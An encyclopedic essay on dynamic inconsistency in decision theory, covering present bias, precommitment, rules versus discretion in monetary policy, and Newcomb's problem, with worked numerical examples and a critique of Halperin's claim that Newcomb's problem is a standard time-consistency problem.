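# Dynamic inconsistency in decision theory: Parfit's hitchhiker, the cloned prisoners' dilemma and related cases

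## Why a later self may refuse an earlier plan

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and preferences. Much of it concerns single choices, but an agent facing a series of choices usually has a plan, which specifies what to do now and at each later point, depending on what has happened by then. An agent is dynamically inconsistent when the plan it judges best at an earlier time is not the one it prefers to continue later, even though nothing unforeseen has happened in between. Economists also call this time inconsistency.

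Economists encountered dynamic inconsistency in consumers who never manage to save and in governments that announce one policy and then prefer another. Philosophers discuss stranger cases. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a traveller stranded in the desert would gladly promise to pay a driver for a lift, but will no longer want to pay once he is in town. In the cloned prisoners' dilemma, someone must decide whether to cooperate with an exact copy of himself. The economist Basil Halperin argued in *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem* (2022) that such puzzles need no new decision theory, because economists have long known how to handle dynamic inconsistency. To judge that claim, we need to look at the economists' own examples and what causes the inconsistency in them.

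A change of plan is dynamically inconsistent only if nothing unforeseen has happened. Suppose a woman plans on Monday to cycle to work on Friday, but wakes on Friday to a storm and takes the bus. She has changed her mind only because of news. If she had written out a full plan on Monday, with an instruction for each kind of weather, the instruction for storms would have been to take the bus. A dynamically inconsistent agent has a plan for exactly the situation that has arisen and remembers the instruction, but would still rather do something else.

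### Strotz's consumer

The modern discussion starts with *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1955), a paper about spendthrifts. Strotz argued that a consumer who is free to reconsider his plan will generally not keep to it, even if his "original expectations of future desires and means of consumption are verified".

Strotz's consumer has a fixed stock to use up over a fixed period, and divides it in the way that gives the most satisfaction, as he weighs things today. He may care more or less about a future pleasure because of its date or because of how far away it is. Strotz's example was the champagne he would drink on his birthday, 26 September. The weight of that pleasure stays the same all summer if it depends on the date, but if it depends on distance, it grows as the day approaches, and the consumer's view of how to divide his stock changes with it.

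Strotz worked in continuous time, but three yearly steps show the same mechanism. Suppose a consumer has 420 units to last through 1956, 1957 and 1958, and his satisfaction from a year's consumption rises with its logarithm, so that each doubling adds the same amount. He gives the current year full weight and every later year half. The best plan then divides the stock in proportion to the weights. In 1956 the weights are 1, ½ and ½, so he plans to consume 210 units that year and 105 in each of the next two. At the start of 1957 he has 210 units left, as planned, but 1957 now has full weight and 1958 has half, so the best division is 140 and 70. He gave the two years equal weight in 1956, and his plan has changed only because 1957 has become the current year.

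Under exponential discounting, the weight shrinks by the same factor with each additional year of distance. With a factor of ½, the weights in 1956 are 1, ½ and ¼, and the best plan is to consume 240, 120 and 60. In 1957 the consumer has 180 left and the weights are 1 and ½, so the best division is still 120 and 60. His later self agrees with the plan, even though it is less generous to 1958 than the other consumer's original plan was. Strotz named this the harmony case, and proved that among weights that depend on distance alone, only those that fall at a constant rate guarantee that the later self will agree with the earlier plan.

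### Present bias

Economists have since settled on a compact formula for the inconsistent consumer, which E. S. Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced in 1968. Seen from period t, the value of a stream of satisfactions u is

U(t) = u(t) + β · [δ·u(t+1) + δ²·u(t+2) + …]

Here δ is the ordinary discount factor for each period of delay, and β is an extra discount on everything in the future. If β equals 1, the formula reduces to exponential discounting. If β is below 1, the agent has what O'Donoghue and Rabin named present-biased preferences in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999). The first consumer above had β = ½ and δ = 1.

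The formula gives a simple account of temptation. Suppose an agent can choose between a reward worth 10 units of satisfaction on Saturday and one worth 15 on Sunday. The table shows how much three agents value each reward on the Monday before and on Saturday.

| Agent | Valued on Monday: Saturday's 10, Sunday's 15 | Valued on Saturday: 10 now, Sunday's 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Present-biased (β = ½, δ = 1) | 5.0, 7.5 | 10.0, 7.5 |
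| Exponential, patient (δ = 0.9) | 5.9, 8.0 | 10.0, 13.5 |
| Exponential, impatient (δ = 0.6) | 0.78, 0.70 | 10.0, 9.0 |

Only the present-biased agent reverses. The impatient exponential agent takes the smaller reward on Saturday, but intended to all along. Before Saturday, the present-biased agent multiplies both rewards by β, so the factor cancels and the agent prefers the larger reward. On Saturday the smaller reward is immediate and no longer multiplied by β, so the agent compares 10 with 15β and reverses if β is below ⅔. An exponential agent compares 10 with 15δ every day, because any further delay applies equally to both rewards. If one plots the two discounted values against time, the present-biased agent's curves cross shortly before Saturday. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites experiments which suggest that such crossings are common in people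 and other animals.

Costs work the same way. O'Donoghue and Rabin imagine a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. They suppose that virtually everyone would choose the seven hours if asked on 1 February, but that most people would be apt to put the work off if asked on 1 April. With δ at 1, the formula yields this reversal for any β below ⅞, so even a rather mild bias is enough.

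A calculation in O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Present Bias* (2015) shows that steep exponential discounting cannot explain any noticeable short-run impatience. They consider a man who cares one per cent more about his satisfaction today than about tomorrow's. If he discounted exponentially, that one per cent would compound over 365 days to a yearly factor of 0.026, so he would care about today nearly forty times as much as about the same day next year, and nobody does. They also warn that experiments offering people dated sums of money reveal less about discounting than one might think, because a person who can borrow and save freely should take whichever payment is worth more at the going rate of interest, however much he loves the present. It therefore matters that the rewards in the weekend example are satisfactions and not payments.

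### Binding oneself, or planning around oneself

Strotz used the word "spendthrift" only for a consumer who overspends year after year because he does not foresee his own changes of plan. A consumer who foresees them can use one of two remedies.

Precommitment means removing a later option or attaching a penalty to it. More broadly, a commitment is any earlier action that removes or outweighs the later temptation to depart from the plan. In 1956, the consumer could secure the division he prefers at that time by putting 105 units into an account that will not open before 1958. An agent with no commitment in force has discretion, and chooses at each moment whatever is best from then on. Strotz found precommitment in Christmas savings clubs, in insurance policies with poor returns, and in his own habit of taking a nine-month salary in twelve instalments although he could have used the interest.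 He thought joining the army was the supreme device open to most people, "unless it be marriage". He was puzzled that people do not bind themselves more often. He suggested that people who are unsure what they will want, or what opportunities they will have, will also give something up to keep their options open.

Some apparent commitments are weaker evidence of foresight than Strotz's list suggests. O'Donoghue and Rabin mention people who keep buying snacks in small, expensive packets. These buyers may be protecting themselves from a large packet at home, or they may believe every time that they will not want much. Savings that are hard to withdraw often pay a higher return, so even someone who does not doubt his future self-control might choose them.

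The other remedy, consistent planning, is for people who cannot bind themselves. Such a person tries to "find the best plan among those that he will actually follow". The consumer of 1956 knows that his 1957 self will take two thirds of whatever he leaves. His best choice is still to consume 210 units, followed by 140 and 70 in the next two years, just as he would without foresight. Saving is less attractive because his 1957 self will take too much of what he saves, but more attractive because he will be short in 1958. With logarithmic satisfaction, the two effects cancel exactly.

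Each of the consumer's selves, counting only consumption from its own year onward, would prefer 200, 140 and 80 to that outcome. The self of 1958 gains ten units. The self of 1957 consumes as much as before and can expect more in 1958. The self of 1956 gives up ten units, which lowers utility by about 0.049 on the logarithmic scale, but the improvement in 1958 adds about 0.067, even at half weight. Yet the consumer of 1956 cannot bring this about by saving ten more units, because his 1957 self would consume 6⅔ of them, and the extra saving would then not be worthwhile. Shefrin (2025), in *Changing Utility Functions and Two-System Economic Models*, states that under hyperbolic discounting generally, the family of present-biased patterns that includes this one, some other plan is better than the consistent plan according to every utility function the person holds over a lifetime.

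Strotz took the motto of his paper from the *Odyssey*, and Ulysses has been the standard illustration ever since. Ulysses must sail past the island of the sirens, whose song makes sailors want to stay for ever. He would most like to hear the song unbound and sail on home. His second choice is to get home tied to the mast, with some discomfort and loss of dignity, and his last is to stay on the island. He predicts that he will stay if he sails unbound, so he orders his crew to tie him up. Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, find it hard to deny that he chooses wisely. They also report the complaint that, although his choice is rational when he makes it, his whole course of conduct is worse by his own standards than another that was physically open to him, since he could have sailed past unbound and not stopped.

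### Three ways through the same tree

The weekend rewards can be arranged, like Ulysses' problem, as a small decision tree with two choice points. On Monday the present-biased agent can have a friend keep Saturday's reward out of reach, for a fee that reduces Sunday's reward from 15 to 13. Or the agent can keep control and choose on Saturday between 10 at once and 15 the next day. Valued from Monday, with β = ½ and δ = 1, using the friend is worth 6.5, keeping control and waiting until Sunday is worth 7.5, and keeping control but taking the 10 on Saturday is worth 5.

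A naive chooser doesn't foresee that it will deviate from its plan. It treats every path through the tree as available, picks the one worth 7.5 and keeps control. On Saturday it compares 10 with 7.5, takes the smaller reward, and ends up with the branch it ranked last on Monday.

A sophisticated chooser plans only what it will actually do. It considers Saturday first, sees that it would take the 10, and rules out waiting without a commitment. On Monday it therefore chooses between paying the friend, which it values at 6.5, and taking the 10 on Saturday, which it values at 5. It pays the friend and gets 13 on Sunday. It would have paid any fee that left it more than 10. Ulysses made the same kind of choice when he had himself tied to the mast, as does Strotz's consistent planner, who buys a commitment if the price is acceptable.

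A resolute chooser carries out the original plan because it adopted that plan. It keeps control on Monday, waits on Saturday, and collects the full 15 without a fee, so no other kind of chooser does better as judged on Monday.

It is much less clear that resolute choice is rational, or even that it makes sense as a description. Steele and Stefánsson ask what it could mean for an agent to choose against its all-things-considered preferences to honour an old plan. They argue that if the agent values keeping its resolutions, that value belongs in the description of the outcomes, and the agent then prefers to wait on Saturday. They side with sophisticated choice. They also doubt that Ulysses is a fair test, because the song changes his attitudes, and the philosopher Edward McClennen and other defenders of resolute choice had different conditions in mind. The weekend tree is open to a similar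 doubt, because its agent's preferences have also changed by Saturday. It shows what resolve would be worth to the agent on Monday, but not whether the agent on Saturday has any reason to be resolute.

### Solving from the end

The sophisticated chooser settled Saturday's choice before Monday's. Game theorists call this method backward induction. They solve a game from its last move to its first, assuming a best choice at every step. The method also applies to a single person if we treat the self in each period as a separate player. The lecture notes *Naive QH Discounting* (2024) do this and identify the sophisticated solution with a subgame perfect equilibrium, which is a set of strategies in which each player does the best it can from every point in the game onwards, including points that play never reaches.

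Foresight of this kind can leave an agent worse off. Suppose a cinema shows a better film each week for four weeks, worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 units, and an agent with β = ½ and δ = 1 may see only one. Before the first week, the best plan is to wait for the last film. The naive agent waits through the first two weeks, expecting to hold out to the end, but takes the 8 in the third week because the final film is then worth only 6.5 to it. The sophisticated agent reasons backwards and foresees that it would take the 8 in the third week. Waiting in the second week would therefore bring only the third film, worth 4 at half weight, so it would take the 5. Waiting in the first week would then bring only the second film, worth 2.5 at half weight, so it takes the 3 and sees the worst film of the four. O'Donoghue and Rabin describe this as unwinding and compare it to what happens in a prisoners' dilemma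 repeated a known number of times.

In the one-shot prisoners' dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can make a binding commitment. The first number in each cell of the table is the first player's payoff.

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| First player defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

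Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. If the other cooperates, defecting yields 5 and cooperating yields 3. If the other defects, defecting yields 1 and cooperating yields 0. So both defect and get 1, although both could have had 3. In the repeated version, each player expects defection in the last round, so neither gains by cooperating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Two players who could sign an enforceable agreement to cooperate would do so, but without enforcement each would want to break it. The consumer's three selves were in much the same position when they failed to reach 200, 140 and 80.

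Backward induction needs a rule for picking the best choice at each step, and philosophers disagree about the rule. Under causal decision theory (CDT) an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. If s stands for the possible states of the world that the act cannot influence, P for the agent's probabilities and u for the value of the outcome, then

CDT value of act a = sum over s of P(s) · u(a, s)

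In the prisoners' dilemma, let q be the probability that the other player cooperates. Cooperating is worth 3q, and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 1 + 4q. Defecting is therefore worth 1 + q more, whatever the value of q.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), which Richard Jeffrey developed in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), an agent chooses the act with the highest expected value conditional on performing it:

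EDT value of act a = sum over s of P(s | a) · u(a, s)

The only change is that the agent uses the probability of each state given the act. Against a stranger whose choice has no connection with one's own, that makes no difference, and an EDT agent also defects. The theories part where an act is a sign of something that it does not cause. A visit to a cardiologist is a sign of heart trouble and no cause of it. A CDT agent leaves that connection out of account in deciding whether to go; a crude EDT agent would count it against going. (Defenders of EDT answer that a patient who already knows about his chest pains learns nothing more about his heart from his own decision to see a doctor.)

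### When tastes stay the same

Strotz attributes the refusal to a change of taste. He calls the 1957 consumer "a different person with a new discount function", though the change is perfectly regular and the consumer could have predicted it. This is only one possible reading, even of the economists' standard example. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, consider a consumer who puts money into an asset that he cannot sell early, so that he won't spend it. On one reading, his later self will want to spend and his earlier self is preventing it. On another, he has a single ranking that holds in every period. He likes best to spend little with the money out of reach, next best to spend freely with the money at hand, and least of all to spend little with the money at hand, because resisting the temptation would take too much effort. He makes the same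 choices on both readings. On the second, his earlier and later selves agree, since he always thought it best to spend freely if the money was at hand.

Other agents abandon their plans even though their preferences never change. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a man wearing a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can go up one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently go back. He cannot feel the difference between neighbouring settings, but the high ones are agony. At every setting he prefers to go up one more, yet he also prefers 0 to 1,000. If he plans to stop at 20, he will want 21 when he gets there, and he already preferred 21 to 20 when he made the plan. A critic can, however, blame his preferences, which are circular and would cause trouble for any plan.

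Arif Ahmed has argued that the choice rule can be at fault even without such preferences. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* reports his example of an agent who wants money throughout and follows CDT. The agent makes a series of choices while knowing in advance that another series would leave it better off.

Parfit's hitchhiker also has stable preferences. Both in the desert and in town, he would rather live than die and would rather keep his money than part with it, and these preferences are not cyclic. Yet in the desert he hopes that he will pay, and once in town he would rather not. Something other than a change in preferences must explain why he would refuse his earlier plan.

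## The central bank's promise and Newcomb's problem

Governments also abandon plans when their preferences haven't changed. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) imagine a government whose goals stay the same and are shared by its citizens, and which knows what effects its policies will have and when. They argue that such a government will usually do worse by choosing the best policy at each date than by following a suitable rule, because citizens try to predict what it will do later and act on those predictions now.

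Kydland and Prescott call a policy "consistent" if the government would choose it afresh at each date, taking the past as given and assuming that it will go on choosing in the same way. This is policy under discretion, and in their examples it is the worse policy. They call the best plan inconsistent because the government will later want to drop it.

### Two periods and a flood plain

Their argument needs only two periods. Let g₁ and g₂ be the government's measures, x₁ and x₂ what people do in each period, and S a measure of how well things turn out for everyone. People look ahead, so x₁ depends on g₂ as well as on g₁. By the second period x₁ is history, and the government picks the g₂ at which a small change would no longer help:

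∂S/∂g₂ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂g₂ = 0

The two terms are the direct effect of the measure and its effect through what people do in the second period. A government that fixes g₂ at the start must also count what people do in the first period because they foresee g₂. It therefore adds a third term:

∂S/∂g₂ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂g₂ + ∂x₁/∂g₂ · [∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂x₂/∂x₁] = 0

The two conditions coincide only if people's earlier behaviour does not respond to g₂, or if the response does not affect S. A government that leaves out the third term still considers the whole future when it chooses. But the third term concerns something that people have already done, so a later government has no reason to count it.

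Suppose it would be best if nobody built in a certain flood plain, although dams and levees would be worth their cost if houses stood there. If people were sure that the government would never build levees, they would stay away. But they know the government will protect any houses that are built, so they build, and the army's engineers then construct the levees. A law against building in the flood plain would prevent this, but an announcement that there will be no levees would not.

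Patents raise a similar problem. Once an invention exists, society does best to let everyone copy it, but a government that cancelled patents for that reason would soon have fewer new inventions. Kydland and Prescott remark that hardly anyone takes the case for cancelling patents seriously. People ask instead how long a patent should last, which is a question about rules. Kydland and Prescott thought economists had failed to see that monetary policy also raises a question about rules.

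### Why a promise of stable prices is hard to believe

In their inflation model, unemployment falls below its usual level when prices rise faster than people expected, and rises above it when prices rise more slowly. The government dislikes both inflation and unemployment. If people expect stable prices, a little unexpected inflation will raise employment somewhat. But people can see this too, so they expect inflation. The government then gets inflation and no more employment than it would have with stable prices.

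Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, use a version that one can work by hand. Let π be inflation and πᵉ the inflation people expected. The policymaker's loss in each period is

(a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

The first term is the cost of inflation, which rises faster the higher inflation goes. The second is the benefit of surprise inflation, which raises employment and shrinks the real value of the government's debt. Barro and Gordon estimate that each extra one per cent of surprise inflation in 1981 would have reduced that value by about $10 billion in the United States. Their policymaker has the same preferences as a typical citizen, and is tempted to create surprise inflation because taxes, benefits and other distortions leave people working less than would be good for everyone.

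If a = 1 and b = 2, the loss is lowest at π = b/a = 2, whatever people expected. The table compares the loss from that choice with the loss from stable prices.

| | Public expects 0 | Public expects 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bank chooses inflation of 2 | −2 (surprise inflation) | 2 (discretion) |
| Bank chooses inflation of 0 | 0 (kept promise) | 4 (disbelieved restraint) |

In each column, inflating lowers the loss by 2. The public can work this out and expects inflation of 2, so the economy ends up with a loss of 2. A promise of stable prices that people believed would have brought the loss down to 0. Before the public forms its expectations, the bank would choose zero inflation if it could bind itself, but afterwards it prefers inflation of 2.

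Two years earlier, Barro and Gordon (1981), in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*, had compared two versions of the bank's problem. In the first, the bank publicly chooses a rule once and for all. Expected inflation then moves with chosen inflation, so the surprise term disappears and the best choice is 0. In the second, the bank chooses afresh in every period. Barro and Gordon describe this bank as having "free will", and they hold expected inflation fixed while it chooses. The two banks have the same preferences and the same knowledge of the economy, but differ in whether the public's expectation moves with their choice of inflation.

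### Two boxes

Philosophers had been arguing about a very similar choice since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle by the physicist William Newcomb. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor, meaning an agent or device that forecasts a choice and acts on the forecast before the choice is made, has already filled the opaque box or left it empty. It put in the million only if it forecast one-boxing, and its forecasts are usually right.

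A CDT agent takes both boxes because nothing it does now can change their contents. If q is the agent's probability that the opaque box is full, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, suggests imagining that the opaque box has no back, so a friend can see inside. Whether the box is full or empty, the friend can see that taking both would bring $1,000 more.

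An EDT agent takes one box because it evaluates each choice using the probability that the box is full given that choice. Suppose the predictor is right 90 per cent of the time, whichever choice a person makes. One-boxing then has an expected value of 0.9 × 1,000,000 = $900,000, and two-boxing has an expected value of 0.1 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = $101,000. One-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent. One-boxers also point out that most people who took one box left with a million dollars, while most who took both left with a thousand.

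### The same order of outcomes

Frydman, O'Driscoll and Schotter (1982), in *Rational expectations of government policy*, applied Newcomb's problem to the government that Kydland and Prescott had described. Broome (1989), in *An economic Newcomb problem*, called the theory of rational expectations a perfect practical example of the problem. Under this theory, people forecast policy as well as their information allows. Weber (2016), in *A robust resolution of Newcomb's paradox*, reports how Broome ranked the government's four outcomes. The best is an unexpected expansion of the money supply, which raises employment. The second is no expansion when nobody expected one, which changes nothing. The third is an expansion that everyone expected, which brings only inflation. The worst is a recession, which follows when people expect an expansion that does not come. The losses in the example above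 give the same ranking, as do the sums in Newcomb's problem.

| Rank | Central bank | Loss | Person with two boxes | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | Inflates, public expected restraint | −2 | Takes both, predictor expected one | $1,001,000 |
| Second | Restrains itself, public expected restraint | 0 | Takes one, predictor expected one | $1,000,000 |
| Third | Inflates, public expected inflation | 2 | Takes both, predictor expected both | $1,000 |
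| Worst | Restrains itself, public expected inflation | 4 | Takes one, predictor expected both | $0 |

In both the central bank's problem and Newcomb's problem, one option is better by a fixed amount whatever the other party expected, yet the agent would give up that amount to be an agent whom others expect to show restraint. *The Hangman's Paradox and Newcomb's Paradox as Psychological Games* places Newcomb's problem among games in which an extra attractive option leaves a player worse off. The extra option in Newcomb's problem is taking the transparent box too, and a player who could not do so would find a million dollars in the other box.

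The matching order is real, but it doesn't make the bank's problem a Newcomb problem. A player in the one-shot prisoners' dilemma also ranks the four outcomes this way, at 5, 3, 1 and 0, and we saw that even an EDT agent defects against a stranger. In Newcomb's problem, the forecast is also probably right *given either choice*, which can't be read off a ranking of outcomes. In Barro and Gordon's 1981 model, the public forms its expectation from the same information that the bank has, so the bank can work out the expectation before it acts, and its own restraint would be no evidence of what the public expects. An EDT banker would therefore inflate too (unless she considered whole policies, a possibility that also arises when both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent). The two theories would disagree about a central bank only if the bank were unsure what the public expects and treated its own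 choice as evidence of it. That might be true of a governor whose habits traders have studied for years.

### Halperin's two dates

In *Newcomb's problem is just a standard time consistency problem*, Halperin calls Newcomb's problem completely equivalent to the central bank's game and concludes that philosophers can treat it just as economists treat monetary policy. He rates his confidence in the whole argument as medium.

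Halperin begins with a person already standing in front of the boxes. The contents of the opaque box are fixed, so the person gains by taking both. Halperin expects readers to resist this, because a reputation for restraint is useful in ordinary life. He therefore asks them to imagine a single choice, removed from ordinary life, that will never be repeated and has no effect on anything later. In that case, he argues, anyone who takes only one box gives up money.

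Halperin then considers a date before the prediction. A person who can bind himself to one-boxing should do so, because the predictor will foresee his choice and put in the million. If he leaves himself free, he will later want both boxes, and the predictor will foresee this, so he will get only the small sum. On Halperin's view, the question of whether to take one box or two has no answer until someone specifies a date, and much of the dispute comes from people switching between the two dates without noticing. He advises adopting a moral code now that would make one take a single box, in case one ever encounters such a machine.

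In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, Yudkowsky starts from the principle that rational agents should win, and notes that one-boxers end up with more money. Halperin replies that two-boxing pays more at the moment of choice, and that one-boxers come out ahead only if we count something that happened earlier. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* gives a related reply, using a two-boxer called Rachel and a one-boxer called Irene. Rachel wishes she had had Irene's disposition when the predictor examined her and had then taken both boxes anyway, but she does not envy Irene's choice. Rewarding a disposition does not necessarily make the acts it leads to reasonable.

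Halperin's most charitable guess is that the inventors of new decision theories want one under which no agent is ever dynamically inconsistent. He calls that a "fool's errand", though he admits he has no proof. He compares it to game theory, where many games have more than one equilibrium. Restricting the players' preferences and circumstances can prevent multiple equilibria, but nobody expects a theory to eliminate them in every game. He would rather see people design rules and incentives under which each agent's best choice is also good for everyone else.

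### What the date leaves open

Halperin is surely right about a theory for all preferences and circumstances, because the present-biased agent of the previous section would take Saturday's smaller reward under either CDT or EDT.

In Newcomb's problem, however, fixing the date at the moment of choice, as Halperin asks, is not enough to settle the answer. A CDT agent still takes both boxes and an EDT agent takes one, even though they have the same preferences and the same information about the predictor. Halperin writes that he cannot tell what the distinction between the two theories means in the contexts he cares about, but his own answer for the moment of choice depends on it, because he follows CDT in holding the contents of the box fixed while comparing the acts. One of his readers preferred to update on each choice before calculating its value, and observed that this was "basically EDT".

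Newcomb's problem is also not dynamically inconsistent for every agent. Suppose the predictor is always right. An EDT agent hopes beforehand that it will take one box and later does so, so it would pay nothing for a way to bind itself. A CDT agent that foresees that it will take both boxes would pay up to $999,000 to bind itself to taking one. The inconsistency depends on both the problem and the agent's decision procedure, which makes it quite different from the consumer's trouble with his savings.

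Yudkowsky gives an example in which EDT and CDT disagree but commitment plays no part. Imagine a gene that makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses, against which chewing gum offers some protection. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers and 99 per cent of non-chewers die of abscesses. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. As with the visit to the cardiologist, a crude EDT agent avoids gum because chewing is a sign of the gene, while a CDT agent chews. The CDT agent had no earlier wish to commit itself to avoiding gum, since no resolution could have changed its genes. In Newcomb's problem, however, a resolution to take one box, made before the prediction, does cause the million to be there. Yudkowsky draws this contrast in a chapter called "Precommitment and Dynamic Consistency", twelve years before Halperin wrote that he had not seen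 researchers in the field state their aim in terms of time consistency.

Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory is meant to make the resolution unnecessary. An agent that follows it treats its decision as the output of a computation that the prediction also depends on, so it takes one box without having promised anything. Yudkowsky argues that a CDT or EDT agent able to rewrite itself would choose to imitate such an agent on "a large class of problems". His claim covers only a restricted set of circumstances, and Halperin allows that restrictions can remove inconsistency.

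Another reader raised the case of someone who wants to write a program that maximises some quantity and may one day meet a predictor. The designer is at Halperin's earlier date and wants a program that will take one box. Halperin's advice to commit is correct here, and he points out elsewhere that submitting a finished program is a kind of commitment. But the designer still has to write the procedure the program will use when it chooses, and that procedure has to work in situations nobody listed in advance.

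A person who follows Halperin's advice to adopt a moral code has the same difficulty. "Take one box" covers only one puzzle, and a rule general enough to cover many, such as "Do whatever you would have committed yourself to doing", looks much like a decision theory. Halperin could answer that the standard theory is enough for choosing the code. That may be true, but the code it picks would then differ from the standard theory in an odd way. A CDT agent adopting a code today gains nothing from one-boxing against a predictor that examined the agent yesterday, so it has reason to make the code apply only to future predictions.

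Hoefer, Viger and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, doubt that the time of the prediction and the time of the choice can be separated so cleanly. They compare a decision with a golf swing, which must include a follow-through after the ball has gone. They argue that a rational person's state of mind is coherent over time, so the choice and the prediction share a cause, and that this undermines the usual argument for two-boxing. The obvious reply is that people sometimes reconsider and reject a view they have held for years. If someone can do that after the predictor has filled the box, the earlier state of mind does not determine the later choice.

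### Is the box really closed?

Halperin suggests in passing that the predictor might be better treated as a player in the game than as part of the environment, and Weber models it that way. In his game, the predictor first fills the opaque box or leaves it empty, and the person chooses without seeing which. The person believes there is a probability p that the predictor will then see the choice and be able to change the contents. The predictor's only aim is to make the contents match the choice.

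Backward induction solves the game. If the predictor gets its second move, it puts the large sum R in the box for a one-boxer and nothing for a two-boxer. Let x be whatever it put there at first, and r the small sum in the transparent box. The person compares

one box: (1 − p)x + pR

both boxes: r + (1 − p)x

The initial contents contribute equally to both sides of the comparison, so they cancel. One-boxing is at least as good as two-boxing when pR ≥ r, or p ≥ r/R, which is one in a thousand with the usual sums. A predictor that knows p can therefore always predict the choice correctly. Someone who thinks a later change is less likely than one in a thousand takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

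This holds for a person who is neutral about risk. Other people have two thresholds, one for each amount the predictor might have put in at first. If a risk-seeking person's p falls between the two thresholds, the predictor can guarantee a correct forecast only by making a threat it would not want to carry out.

Weber's p measures the person's doubt about whether the box is closed, not how good the predictor is. Newcomb's problem as philosophers discuss it stipulates that the contents cannot change after the prediction, so p is zero and Weber's agent takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does. Weber has shown how little doubt about this stipulation it takes to make one-boxing right, which may partly explain why so many sensible people are drawn to it. He has not shown that one-boxing is right in the original problem.

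A post at Econlib defends taking both boxes against a predictor that is right 99.999 per cent of the time, but only one box against a predictor that is always right, on the ground that the choice then causes the prediction. This is a strange place to switch, since an EDT agent switches at 50.05 per cent and a CDT agent who thinks the contents are fixed never switches.

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, gives a better reason for caring about accuracy: different levels of accuracy require different methods of prediction. Neal rejects the philosopher Arif Ahmed's claim that Newcomb's problem is a science-fictional situation that no real person will ever face. A predictor could examine people by ordinary means, look up their school records, and use statistical patterns to predict their choices somewhat better than chance, which is enough for CDT and EDT to conflict. Neal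 also requires that people have plenty of time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, because any thinking they did earlier might influence the prediction. Under these conditions, he argues for taking both boxes.

Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require a machine that simulates the person's thoughts, which is far beyond present technology. On a functionalist view of the mind, under which consciousness depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious and have the same experience as the real person. Someone looking at the two boxes therefore could not tell whether he was the real person or the simulation. If he is the simulation, his choice comes before the prediction and causes it. Let s be his probability of being the simulation, and suppose that he cares about what the real person takes home. One-boxing then gains s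 × 1,000,000 and costs (1 − s) × 1,000, so a CDT agent should take one box if s is above roughly one in a thousand. Weber's threshold is almost the same, because in both cases there is a slight chance that the choice comes early enough to affect the contents.

Neal therefore agrees with Halperin that the puzzle needs no new theory, but he analyses only the moment of choice. He gets both one-boxing and two-boxing from CDT by changing how the predictor works. His case for one-boxing depends on functionalism and on the claim that only simulation could make a predictor nearly perfect. He also has to answer Newcomb Insurance, Ahmed's example in which a CDT agent knowingly makes the worse series of choices. People often defend two-boxing by saying that one should not choose an act one knows to be worse for oneself than an identifiable alternative. According to *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC,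 ch.s 7 and 8)*, Ahmed thinks that whatever supports this principle also supports it for series of choices. Neal answers that nobody could set up the insurance problem by realistic means, and that with a simulating predictor CDT leads to a sensible decision after one deals with some instability. The first reply will not satisfy anyone who thinks a theory of rational choice should also work in imaginary cases.

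### Rules, delegates and reputations

Economists have mostly looked for ways to make good promises believable. Kydland and Prescott wanted simple rules, so that everyone could see when a policymaker had broken one. They suggested Congress might legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years, which would leave hardly any room for surprise. They also thought workers who controlled a government might rationally accept a constitution that barred them from seizing the owners' capital, since owners who felt safe would invest more and wages would rise.

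A government can also delegate the decision to somebody who dislikes inflation more than it does. In the example above, society has a = 1, while a banker with a = 4 and the same b would choose inflation of ½. The public would expect ½, and society's loss, measured by its own preferences, would fall from 2 to 0.125. The banker needs no willpower, because at every date he is doing what he thinks best, but the government must bind itself not to overrule him when it would like surprise inflation.

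In a 1983 paper, Barro and Gordon examine whether reputation can replace a formal rule. Suppose the public believes the bank's announced rule as long as the bank keeps it, and after a breach expects the discretionary rate for one period. Under a rule of zero inflation, cheating lowers the bank's loss this period by 2 and raises its loss next period by 2. Because the bank discounts the next period, it would cheat, so the public will not believe an announcement of zero inflation.

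The bank can credibly promise a slightly looser rule, because it would gain less by cheating on it. If the bank multiplies next period's losses by 0.9, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is about 0.105. At that rate, the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment are both about 1.8. If it multiplies them by 0.5, the lowest credible rate is about 0.67. Barro and Gordon describe the result generally as a weighted average of discretion and the ideal rule, closer to discretion when the policymaker is impatient.

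Other punishments would support other rates, and the theory does not determine which punishment the public will use. In *Expectations, Credibility, and Time-Consistent Monetary Policy*, Ireland (1998) attributes this multiplicity to the assumption of rational expectations and proposes other restrictions, under which a central bank can build credibility.

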